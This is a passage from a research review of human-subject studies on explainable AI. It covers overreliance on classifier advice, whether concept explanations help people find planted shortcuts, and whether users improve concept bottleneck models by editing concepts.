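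The model was right on half of the photographs. The sensitivity and bias in the table are calculated from the average acceptance rates.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 41.2% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Similar photographs | about 96% | 33.2% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
| Matching parts | 86.0% | 53.5% | 1.17 | −0.50 |

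Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar photographs tend to fool people, while matching parts help them reject errors. They suggest that the part-matching method chose more varied photographs, which gave people more evidence against a wrong label. But the table suggests that the two groups differed mainly in how willingly they accepted predictions. People who saw similar photographs were, if anything, better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, but they missed more errors because they accepted more predictions overall.

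The best format therefore depends on how often the classifier is wrong. In ordinary use, these classifiers were wrong on about 15% of bird photographs. If people accepted predictions at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge about 87% of them correctly with similar photographs, 83% without explanations and 81% with matching parts. Matching parts, which did best in the experiment, would then do worst, although it might still be preferable if missed errors had very serious consequences.

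Each group also worked with a different classifier, and some classifiers' errors may have been easier to spot. A fairer comparison used the same classifier and retrieved photographs, with and without the boxes. Accuracy was 69.7% with the boxes and 65.7% without them, so showing which parts matched helped. On everyday objects, where people needed less help, the group without explanations had the highest accuracy.

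### When the explanation itself is wrong

An explanation can be wrong even if the prediction is right. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) tested this with 136 people who identified 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The AI was right about half of the birds, and half of the explanations were incorrect both when it was right and when it was wrong. A written explanation counted as incorrect if it misdescribed the predicted species, and a set of three example photographs counted as incorrect if at least two showed other species.

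Correct examples of a wrongly predicted species were especially misleading. When experienced birders had identified a bird correctly but the AI disagreed, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the AI's example photographs were incorrect, but only 29% of the time if the photographs were correct. The correct examples were three photographs of the same wrong species, which were apparently more convincing than a mixture. The correctness of written explanations made no such difference.

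Incorrect examples also hurt decisions when the AI was right. Less experienced participants who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one 26 percentage points less often when the examples were incorrect. With written explanations, the gap was only three points. Participants may have taken matching examples as a sign that the prediction was reliable. That cue was useless in this experiment because Spitzer and colleagues made incorrect explanations equally common for right and wrong predictions. With a real model, mixed examples might well be more common when the prediction is wrong, so paying attention to them could help.

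In an experiment on architectural styles reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), incorrect written explanations made people worse at the task even after they stopped working with the AI.

### What reduces overreliance?

Making errors easy to see worked best in the maze experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a partial explanation that stopped where the AI's path hit a wall, and a full one that turned blue from that point on. The partial path reduced overreliance compared with showing only the AI's suggestion, but it was not clearly better than the ordinary highlighted path. With the blue path, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. But only 15 people saw it. The researchers also knew in advance where every error was, and a real system that could mark its own errors so reliably could correct them instead.

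Participants also followed wrong suggestions less often when they were paid more for correct answers. In an experiment with 114 people on the largest mazes, they earned one cent per correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. The researchers' estimates appear to be in log-odds. If so, the larger bonus cut the odds of following a wrong suggestion by about 60%, while the highlighted path cut them by about 80% in the first experiment and about 90% in this one.

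Researchers have also tried to make people think before they follow advice, for example by having them wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct predictions. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. In studies by Chen, Liao and colleagues and by Spitzer and colleagues, all participants gave an answer before seeing the advice, and many still gave up a correct one. Neither study had a group that saw the advice straight away, so the effect of deciding first remains unclear.

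Giving people reasons they can judge for themselves also helps. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. When the AI was wrong, people reached the right answer 27.5% of the time if they saw only its prediction and 47.5% if they also saw an explanation written by a language model. They also agreed with correct predictions more often (89.2% against 62.5%), so the gain did not come from greater suspicion of the AI. Readers can follow an argument about a logic question and find a flaw in it, whereas a lay person can't easily judge a claim about a sparrow's markings. Explanations by human experts helped less when the AI was wrong (36.2%), so the way an argument is written probably matters too.

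Showing evidence for several answers might stop people from considering only the model's choice. HIVE's task with four species came close to testing this, but Grad-CAM maps didn't help people when the model was wrong, and the prototype version didn't include such cases.

Most of these remedies have not been tested with concept explanations. The studies of bonuses and partial paths used mazes, and the LSAT explanations were arguments in prose. The experiment with measures that slowed people down comes closest, because it explained the calories in a meal by listing the ingredients, which are properties a person can recognise.

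## Can people find a planted shortcut with concept explanations?

People often find a planted shortcut when an explanation isolates or names it, for example a black border around a picture, or the word "cat" in a list of reasons for the label "keyboard". They do much worse when they have to infer the shortcut from what many example pictures have in common.

A model that relies on a shortcut can seem to have learned its task. Researchers call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and failed when he couldn't see them. A model similarly fails when its shortcut is missing, so it is useful to find the shortcut before anyone depends on the model.

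It is hard to score what participants say about an ordinary model's flaws because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers therefore plant a flaw, which they can do by adding an irrelevant mark to the training pictures of one class or by choosing training pictures in which two things always appear together. They can also simulate a flawed model by assembling its explanations by hand.

Training on such pictures doesn't guarantee that the model uses the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, check this with a "spurious score". If s is the shortcut and j is the class it goes with, then

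spurious score = P(model predicts j for x with s added | model does not predict j for x).

A model counts as flawed if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut tested.

The questions researchers ask participants also matter. Some ask which features the model uses, and others ask whether participants would recommend it. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found that people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so someone who recommends a flawed model may have seen the flaw.

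### A black border

The clearest success comes from Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Their method builds on an older one that starts from the model's output and passes "relevance" backwards through the network. Each unit j divides its relevance R among the units i that feed into it:

R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R(j),

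where z_ij is what unit i contributed to j's input and z_j is the total. Concept relevance propagation lets relevance pass only through chosen channels (groups of units that respond to the same pattern anywhere in the picture), and treats each channel as a concept. The result is a map of where that concept mattered in the picture. The user also sees parts of other pictures in which the same concept mattered most.

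Achtibat and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Crowd workers saw explanations of both models' predictions for pictures with the border and judged whether the border had affected each prediction. A separate group of 25 people saw each of the five explanation methods, one based on concepts and four on saliency. The table shows the results for the concept method and the best and worst saliency methods. The last column is calculated from the other two.

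| Explanation | Border mattered, and participants said so | Border did not matter, and participants said so | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% | 1.83 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 0.09 |

Participants did significantly better with concepts than with any of the saliency methods. With concepts, they still blamed the border in 27% of the cases where it had no effect, compared with 47% with Grad-CAM. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients maps did barely better than chance but were the most confident in their answers.

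The participants knew about the border before they started, so the study tested whether they could confirm a suspicion. Achtibat and colleagues say this knowledge may have affected the results. The concept method was also the only one that showed example pictures, so part of its advantage may have come from the examples rather than from the separate maps for each concept.

### Deleting words from a list

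With a bottleneck model, people can remove a shortcut without being told what it is, provided that its name appears in the list of concepts. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn an already trained network into a bottleneck model. If f(x) is the network's internal representation of a picture and c_i is the direction that stands for concept i, the picture's score for that concept is

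⟨f(x), c_i⟩ / ‖c_i‖².

The model predicts the class from a weighted sum of these scores. A user can "prune" a concept, which sets its weight for a class to zero. Unlike an intervention, pruning changes the model's behaviour on every picture.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built nine scenarios with a planted shortcut. In one, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat, but no test picture of a keyboard did. Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers saw the ten concepts that counted most in favour of the affected class and chose which to prune. They did not know what the shortcut was and received no feedback on accuracy until the end. They pruned an average of 3.65 concepts per scenario, in about 34 seconds.

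| What happened to the model | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% |
| Random pruning of as many concepts | 60.4% |
| Pruning by participants | 71.9% |
| Pruning by an algorithm that used test results | 74.0% |
| Further training on pictures without the shortcut | 82.4% |

Every participant improved the model on average across the nine scenarios. They achieved over 80% of the algorithm's gain, and so most of the improvement available from the list. The remaining gap to 82.4% is due more to the limits of pruning than to the participants' judgement.

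Participants could prune concepts well without understanding the model, because they only had to know that a cat is not part of a keyboard. They could also infer from the task that something in the list might be wrong. And they could remove only concepts in the researchers' vocabulary.

Pruning doesn't always improve a model, even if people choose sensible concepts to remove. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) had six users mark irrelevant concepts in PIP-Net, a prototype model that shows its concepts as image patches, and in a post-hoc bottleneck with named concepts. One dataset contained waterbirds and landbirds. In its training set, 1,057 pictures of waterbirds had water in the background and only 56 had land. The other dataset contained cats and dogs, with a shortcut based on whether the picture was taken indoors or outdoors.

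The table gives worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group of pictures where it does worst. For the last column, Enouen and Galhotra used the marked concepts to change how much each training picture counted, and added images of those concepts to some pictures so that the concepts no longer predicted the class.

| Model and pictures | Original | Marked concepts removed | Retrained with the users' feedback |
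|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 89.3% |

Removal helped PIP-Net a little and hurt the post-hoc bottleneck, whose results varied widely between sessions. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the post-hoc bottleneck used only 10 to 30 concepts, so it had few others to rely on without its shortcut, while PIP-Net had 100 to 200. The users' judgements were still useful, since retraining with their feedback worked better than ordinary retraining after removal in all four cases.

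Results after retraining were similar when a language model, rather than users, judged the named concepts, with 58.3% on the birds and 87.5% on the cats and dogs. This fits the idea that the task mostly requires general knowledge about these animals.

Named concepts were sometimes harder to judge than pictures. Pairs of users who examined the same PIP-Net model, which shows concepts as pictures, agreed on 97.9% of the bird concepts and 82.4% of the cat and dog concepts. With named concepts, agreement was 51.4% and 44.8%. A word can be more ambiguous than a picture of bamboo forest. "Blueness", for instance, could refer to a bird's feathers or to the water behind it.

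### Knowing what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether it helps to suspect a shortcut in advance. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess a dog-breed classifier. Only one of the two groups knew which shortcuts the model might use. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

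They saw SmoothGrad saliency maps, concept scores from TCAV, the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Flawed model, uninformed | Flawed model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
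| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the flawed model. Those who were warned but saw no explanations still gave it a 4.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for uninformed participants, but the ratings are slightly more encouraging. Those who saw TCAV or SmoothGrad explanations gave the flawed model a median rating one point lower than the normal one, while those without explanations gave both a median of 4. The explanations seem to have made people more hesitant, though not enough to reject the flawed model. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and the ratings don't show whether anyone identified the shortcut.

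TCAV scores only the concepts that an analyst chooses to test, so it can miss a shortcut the analyst hasn't thought of. Adebayo and colleagues tested it on a model that estimated age from hand X-rays and had learned to associate a hospital's tag with children before puberty. The scores revealed the shortcut when "hospital tag" was one of the concepts tested, but when they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly from those of a normal model.

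Methods that discover concepts automatically might remove the need to guess, but they can also miss a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues found that ACE's segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and did not work for a striped pattern or a blurred background. The blur was hard to detect even with TCAV and a concept made specifically for it.

TCAV did have one advantage over saliency maps. The maps often highlighted the tag even when the model did not use it, so an engineer who relied on them could have rejected a sound model.

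### Two invented animals

Sixt and colleagues tested discovered concepts on a harder problem, and people did worse with them than by guessing. The researchers generated pictures of two invented animals, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", each made of eight blocks. The animals differ in one pair of legs, which points inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. When the legs are almost exactly in between, the animal's colour is a clue, because Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Block shape also tends to differ between the animals, but only when the legs already show which animal it is.

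Sixt and colleagues used computer-generated pictures, so they could change one attribute at a time and see how the model's predictions changed. Changing the leg position flipped 41.7% of predictions, colour 7.1% and block shape 3.9%. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, but in no consistent direction. The correct answers were that legs, colour and shape were relevant, and background and posture were not. Shape counted as relevant because its effect was more consistent than that of posture, but the case for it is fairly weak, since bending the animal's body flipped almost as many predictions (3.6%).

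Participants had academic degrees, watched three tutorial videos and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Each person saw 50 pictures in one of three forms:

- The baseline arranged pictures in five columns by the model's output, from "very certain" that the animal was a Peeky to "very certain" that it was a Stretchy.
- The concept explanation showed five automatically discovered concepts as rows of example pictures, with the relevant regions highlighted.
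- The counterfactual explanation showed how a picture would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

The network in this experiment can run in reverse, which makes it possible to compute the counterfactual pictures directly. If φ(x) is the network's representation of a picture and w is the direction that separates the two animals, the altered picture is

x′ = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αw),

where α sets the size of the change.

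Of the 240 people who took part, 192 gave valid responses. They judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Explanation | All attributes | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
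| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

People who saw concepts drew the wrong conclusions quite consistently. About 81% of them said the background was relevant, and more than half said the legs, which mattered most, were irrelevant.

Participants' written answers explain some of the missed features, but not why so many people chose the background. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and in every picture. One participant dismissed the legs because the highlighting covered the whole animal and not just the legs and spine.

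Highlighted regions also make it hard to distinguish features that occupy the same place, such as an animal's colour and shape. Sixt and colleagues expected this problem and predicted before the experiment that concepts would do worse than the baseline.

The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of concept explanation. The five concepts correlated only weakly with the model's output (0.21 to 0.34), so they may have described it poorly. The researchers also left animal labels off the concept rows because the weak correlations would have made the labels confusing. The baseline group, by contrast, could see how the model had classified every picture, and many used this in their reasoning. A list with named concepts such as "blue animal" might have worked much better.

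Counterfactuals did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but they helped people recognise that the legs and the colour were relevant. The counterfactuals also changed the background very slightly along with the relevant features. Twenty-one participants noticed this change, and 12 of them wrongly concluded that the background was relevant.

Some of the difficulty came from people's own assumptions rather than the explanations. Many people in all three groups expected a relevant feature to fit every picture. They saw both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies and decided that colour didn't matter, although a feature is relevant if it makes one animal more likely. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias.

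### The same background five times

People may not object to a shortcut even when it is easy to see. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, reused the railway scenario from Müller's earlier study, again explaining each of a simulated AI's decisions with five example pictures.

The AI had used a feature if it was the same in all five pictures as in the classified one, and had not used it if it matched in only two or three. Of the four features the researchers varied this way, the person's distance from the tracks, direction and action were relevant to danger, and the background was not. If an AI uses only relevant features, its five pictures should therefore have varied backgrounds.

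Fifty-nine people completed 128 trials each and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. Before the experiment, they watched a video explaining that the example pictures could be too similar to the classified one, and that in that case the AI might not recognise other scenes.

| Feature | Average rating when it stayed the same | Average rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
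| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People rated the AI higher when it kept to the relevant features, but they did not rate it lower when it kept to the background, where the small difference was not significant. Forty participants were indifferent to the background, with less than five points between their two ratings, while 14 preferred the same background and five preferred variation, so the small difference was not the result of strong opposing views cancelling out.

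Participants sometimes even favoured the shared background when the person's distance from the tracks varied but the action stayed the same. The explanation then implied that the AI was using the background and ignoring the most important sign of danger, as it would with a shortcut. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have wanted at least something to match.

They also suggest that people replaced a difficult question, whether the AI should use the background, with an easier one, whether the background matters to danger. Participants may have decided that it doesn't and ignored it.

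The study can't show whether people recognised the shortcut, because participants gave ratings but were not asked which features the AI used. Someone could have noticed the repeated background and still given a high rating because the AI's decision was correct. The AI and its explanations were also simulated, and the participants were not railway experts. With a real model, a repeated background might only mean that most of the training pictures came from one place.

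### Why isolated flaws are easier to find

Müller and Klausing point out that earlier successes mostly involved features that fit in a small image patch. Someone who sees such a patch only has to decide whether it should matter. When the flaw is a feature repeated across pictures, people have to notice what the pictures share, then work out that the model relies on it, and then judge that it shouldn't.

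People can go wrong at any of these steps. Many participants in the experiment with invented animals saw that colours varied within each class and wrongly inferred that colour was irrelevant. In the railway experiment, the repetition was exact and easy to spot, so people more likely failed to see it as a problem than failed to notice it. Repetition in real data would be harder to notice. Müller and Klausing give the example of a model whose pictures all come from rural areas or were all taken in sunny weather.

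The husky and wolf scenario fits this pattern. Participants did well there with the crops Fel and colleagues showed them, which can show snow or grass separately from the animal.

These studies differ in much more than how isolated the flaw was. For example, the people who looked for the black border knew about it in advance, while those who studied the invented animals had to consider five attributes. The informed participants in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment can be compared more directly, because they had the same warning and assessed the same flawed model. Their median rating was 2 with TCAV, which can score a suspected shortcut separately, and 3 with saliency maps, which cannot.

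Researchers have also used concept explanations to find a shortcut that nobody planted. Achtibat and colleagues noticed that a saliency map for a picture of a safe highlighted a band across the middle, where there was a faint watermark. Example pictures for the channels active there showed white strokes in written characters. The researchers then searched for other classes that relied on one of these channels and found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops and can openers.

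They could use each clue to find the next, whereas participants in the experiments had to judge a fixed display. The same channel also helped the model recognise spider webs and a puma's whiskers, so removing it everywhere could have made the model worse at recognising them.

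## Do people make a bottleneck model better by correcting its concepts?

People who can correct a bottleneck model's concepts have so far done no better, on average, than people who can only read them. Corrections raise accuracy in simulations, where a program supplies the true value of each concept. Real users often change nothing, sometimes change values that were right, and sometimes fix a concept that makes no difference to the answer.

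### What the simulations assumed

The original evidence comes from Koh and colleagues, who tested corrections on knee x-rays as well as birds. The x-ray model rated ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used them to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. When a program replaced the model's ratings of two concepts with radiologists' ratings, the root mean square error fell from just over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird model also improved substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups of concepts (all the wing colours form one group, for example).

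Koh and colleagues thought the x-ray result hinted that a radiologist and the model together might outperform either alone, but said human studies were needed to show this. They called the bird results optimistic because the program made no mistakes and because they assumed that all birds of a species share the same attributes. That assumption may matter a great deal, because if the "true" wing colour is the one most birds of the species have, a correction gives the model information about the species as well as the photograph. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, found that bird models did markedly better with species-level corrections than with what individual annotators had recorded.

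Researchers still report "human intervention" results from tests with no human participants. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes models that classify a picture from a written caption. Its intervention test added the top concept of the true class to the caption, which raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the models most often got wrong. A person would already have to know the right class to supply that concept.

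In an automated test in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), correcting concepts raised accuracy on birds from 76.5% to 83.2%. The corrections fixed 61% of the wrong predictions but made 10% of the right ones wrong. Because most predictions were initially right, this meant roughly one new error for every two fixed.

### From a correction to a better answer

For a correction to help, the person has to notice that a concept is wrong and know its right value, and the model has to give that concept enough weight. The arithmetic is simple in the bottleneck models that Bogani and colleagues built for their experiments. Each concept has a value between −1 (absent) and +1 (present), and the model adds up the values after multiplying each by a weight. If a person changes concept j from ĉⱼ to c̃ⱼ, the total changes by

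wⱼ(c̃ⱼ − ĉⱼ),

where wⱼ is the concept's weight. Suppose a positive total means "Savannah sparrow" and a negative one "Le Conte's sparrow". The total for a photograph of a Savannah sparrow is −0.9, partly because the model has missed the striped chest and given it a value of −0.5. The user clicks on "striped chest", which sets it to +1. If the weight is 0.8, the total rises by 1.2 to +0.3 and the label becomes correct. If the weight is 0.4, the total rises only to −0.3, and the label stays wrong even though the user was right about the chest.

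An accurate correction can also make a correct label wrong. If a model has made two mistakes that cancel out, fixing only one can let the other change the label. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) points out that the label can be wrong even when all the concepts are right.

The effect of corrections also depends on how researchers train the model. Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model with far more emphasis on the grade than on the concepts. Inserting true concept values slightly increased that model's error because its internal values did not match the named concepts well. Corrections worked best in models that had learned to compute the answer from true concepts, but on x-rays these models were slightly less accurate without corrections.

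Some variants also let information about the picture reach the label without passing through the concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that a model with less of this bypass gained more from correct concept values and lost more from incorrect ones. A model that responds more to its users' corrections is therefore also harmed more by their mistakes.

### Twelve clinicians and ten skin images

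Furby and colleagues used people instead of a program. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. As a second opinion, they had the predictions of a bottleneck model with 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". The model was right on 70% of these images. Everyone could adjust the concepts with sliders, and half also saw saliency maps.

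Seven of the twelve participants moved a slider at least once, and two people made nearly 60 of the 93 changes. Furby and colleagues counted a change as error correction if the participant changed the concept only once for that image and moved it to within 0.1 of 0 or 1. They counted all other changes as exploration, such as trying intermediate values to see how the model would respond. By this definition, 48 changes were corrections and 45 were exploration. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

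The changes generally maintained or improved the concepts' accuracy, but they did not generally improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues infer that the model and the clinicians relied on different concepts. That may be true, but the result includes the exploratory changes. A clinician who switches off "plaque" to see what happens isn't claiming the plaque is absent, so a wrong diagnosis afterwards doesn't show that a correction failed.

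The clinicians' own accuracy was 78.6% among the seven who used the sliders and 78.0% among the five who didn't. With so few people, the true difference could be as large as about ten points in either direction.

In the study by Furby and colleagues, clinicians' diagnoses matched the model's original ones 65.6% of the time on images where they moved a slider, compared with 81.8% on the other images (p = 0.03). Since the model was right 70% of the time, the researchers conclude that interventions helped clinicians trust it to the right degree. But clinicians may have moved the sliders because they already disagreed with the model, in which case the interventions didn't cause the disagreement. Agreeing with the model 66% of the time also doesn't mean agreeing with it when it was right.

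The paper also reports that agreement rose to 78.1% after interventions. This figure counts a match with any diagnosis the model displayed for the image, before, during or after the changes, so people who made more changes had more chances to match. Agreement with the final diagnosis on screen was 65.6%, the same as before the interventions.

### Blackjack with a good and a bad adviser

The larger experiment avoids some of these problems because Furby and colleagues randomly varied what people saw. The 104 participants were lay people, mostly university staff and students. Each played 15 games of Blackjack, the last 14 with an AI that recommended moves. The concepts included the total of the player's cards, whether the player had an ace worth 11, and the dealer's first card. A move counted as right if it matched a published strategy guide, whether or not the player won.

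Half the participants used an accurate model and half used a degraded one, trained on cards whose aces and sevens looked different from those in the game. The accurate model got 99.8% of concepts and 98.9% of moves right, and the degraded one got 96.4% of concepts and 81.3% of moves right. Move accuracy was 17.6 points lower in the degraded model even though concept accuracy was only 3.4 points lower, presumably because one misread card can change the best move.

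At one point, the paper mistakenly gives the concept figures as the models' accuracy at choosing moves. This makes people look far too distrustful of the degraded model. They agreed with it 74.6% of the time, which is 22 points below its concept figure of 96.4% but only 7 points below its actual accuracy at choosing moves, 81.3%.

The table shows how often participants chose the right move.

| What participants had besides the recommended move | Accurate model | Degraded model |
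|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts and sliders, never used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts and sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Concepts, sliders and saliency maps, sliders never used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Concepts, sliders and saliency maps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

People who could read the concepts but not change them did better than people who saw only the recommended move (p = 0.042). This is the best result for concept explanations in the experiment, but its significance depends on how it is tested. The test was one-tailed, so it could detect only an improvement, and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08. Furby and colleagues report ten such tests across their two experiments without adjusting for their number, and none of the results would remain significant after a standard adjustment.

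Of the 52 people who had sliders, 23 used them. They made 243 changes, of which 83 counted as corrections and 160 as exploration. Only 29 of the 243 changed the recommended move. All the changes came from about 60 moves in the 728 games the 52 people played with the AI. People seemed to learn where changes were worthwhile. They changed correct concepts less often as the games went on, but kept making about two changes per move when concepts were wrong.

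People who used the sliders were not significantly more accurate than people who had sliders but didn't use them (p = 0.195), or than people who had no sliders (p = 0.27). The text describes a trend in favour of intervening, but the published accuracy table seems to contradict it, giving 83.3% for people who intervened and 84.7% for people who didn't. The two rows are probably swapped, because all four groups that used the sliders scored at least 83.4%, so their average cannot be 83.3%.

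Comparing people who chose to use the sliders with people who chose not to is also misleading, because the users may have been more motivated or better at Blackjack. A fairer comparison is between everyone who had sliders, whether or not they used them, and those who could only read the concepts. With the accurate model, which left almost nothing to correct, people with sliders averaged between 83% and 87%, below the concepts-only group's 91%. With the degraded model, the results were mixed. Each of the eight original groups had only about 13 people, so neither pattern is reliable.

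Furby and colleagues also found that people agreed with the model more often on moves where they used the sliders (86.7%) than on other moves (77.1%, p = 0.041). This again counts a match with any recommendation the model displayed. Counting only the original recommendation, agreement on slider moves was 76.7%, no higher than on other moves. A player who wants to take another card can move the sliders until the model recommends it, so the higher agreement is little evidence that players trust the model.

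### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, with experiments on fraudulent emails and two species of sparrow. Some participants could click on a concept to switch it on or off. The study avoided sliders because a concept such as "striped chest" is hard to interpret when it is set to half. Participants who could switch concepts were 83% accurate in both experiments, about the same as those who could only see them.

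The benefits of editing seem to depend on the task, as these figures show:

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |
| Concepts changed when the model's value was wrong | 22% | 33% |
| Concepts changed when the model's value was right | 9% | 5% |
| Participants' accuracy on items where they changed something | 82% | 88% |
| Participants' accuracy on other items | 83% | 79% |
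| Model's accuracy on test items with its own concepts | 92% | 81% |
| Model's accuracy on test items with true concepts | 93% | 100% |

The last two rows explain much of the difference. Perfect corrections would have raised the email model's accuracy by only about one percentage point but removed every error on the sparrows. Bogani and colleagues blame the subjective email concepts, but with so little to gain, corrections would probably have achieved little even if the concepts had been perfectly clear.

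People also had trouble correcting the concepts, changing 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones. On the full set of test emails, only about 10% of the model's concept values were wrong. At that rate, about four in five changes would have introduced an error. That share was probably lower in the experiment, which included extra emails that the model had misclassified. Still, corrections would have outnumbered new errors only if more than 29% of the values had been wrong. Some of these errors may have been reasonable disagreements. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts, they initially agreed on 74% of the labels for the emails and 90% for the sparrows.

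On the sparrows, participants who changed at least one concept during the experiment were 86% accurate, compared with 79% for people who saw only the model's label (p = 0.049). This comparison excludes the less engaged third of the first group, who changed no concepts, but keeps everyone in the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the result, because excluding the same kind of participant did not improve results as much on the emails.

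The researchers' own estimates weaken that argument. On the sparrows, the editable group's odds of a right answer were 1.98 times those of people who had no AI, and 2.69 times when the researchers left out non-users. On the emails, where corrections could barely help, the same exclusion raised the figure from 1.65 to 2.04. So at least part of the improvement on the sparrows may reflect who chose to click rather than their corrections.

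Even the people who made changes were right on only 65% of the sparrows the model misclassified. People with no AI were right on roughly 70% of these, judging by the reported averages. Corrections may have helped people resist the model's errors, but apparently not enough to offset the influence of a wrong label.

Editing may help in a different way, by stopping people from rejecting a correct label because of a wrong concept. When participants could only read the concepts, those who saw more wrong ones seemed less likely to follow a correct label. This drop did not appear when participants could edit the concepts. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.042) and came from an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, so it needs a dedicated test.

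### When people don't know the right value

To correct an error, people must know the right value as well as notice the mistake. Collins and colleagues separately tested how well people supply these values. They showed 89 people two bird photographs each and asked about all 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour and tail shape, collecting 4,984 answers. For tail shape, for example, participants marked every shape they found plausible, rather than just one, and gave each a probability. If a branch hid the tail, they could spread their answer over several shapes.

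Most people's probabilities were reasonably accurate, partly because it is easy to give "purple" a zero for most birds, but a few people's were very poor. On average, people overestimated the probability of likely options and underestimated the probability of unlikely ones. Collins and colleagues suggest that people may have saved effort by marking only a few options and rounding near-certainty up to 100%.

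The researchers then gave these answers to bird models in place of the models' own concept values. Some answers corrected a wrong prediction, and others made a correct prediction wrong. Models trained only on definite labels performed poorly when given uncertain ones. Training on uncertain labels helped, but in a simulated test, too much uncertainty in training made a model worse.

Simpler ways of expressing doubt also have problems. In the original bird dataset, annotators could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". When Collins and colleagues changed only the probability assigned to "probably", the models' accuracy sometimes changed dramatically.

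The participants never saw a model's prediction, so the study shows how good people's concept values are when asked for, not whether people would notice a model's error. Its results may also be too pessimistic, because the models consistently got about half of the photographs wrong. The mixed results suggest asking people only about concepts they can judge better than the model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) likewise notes that the value of interventions depends on which concepts and cases people have to check.

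### Editing a profile and steering attention

People are better able to correct concepts that describe themselves. In *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations*, Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023) built a bottleneck-style system that recommends texts from an editable profile of the user's interests. In a user study, people improved their recommendations by editing their profiles. Furby and colleagues, summarizing the study, give the improvement as 20 to 47%.

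This finding is encouraging for personal preferences but is weak evidence about diagnoses or species. Users know their own interests best, but few people know what a Savannah sparrow's throat should look like. Editing a profile, like pruning a concept, can also improve many later results, while correcting a model's description of one bird's chest helps with only one photograph.

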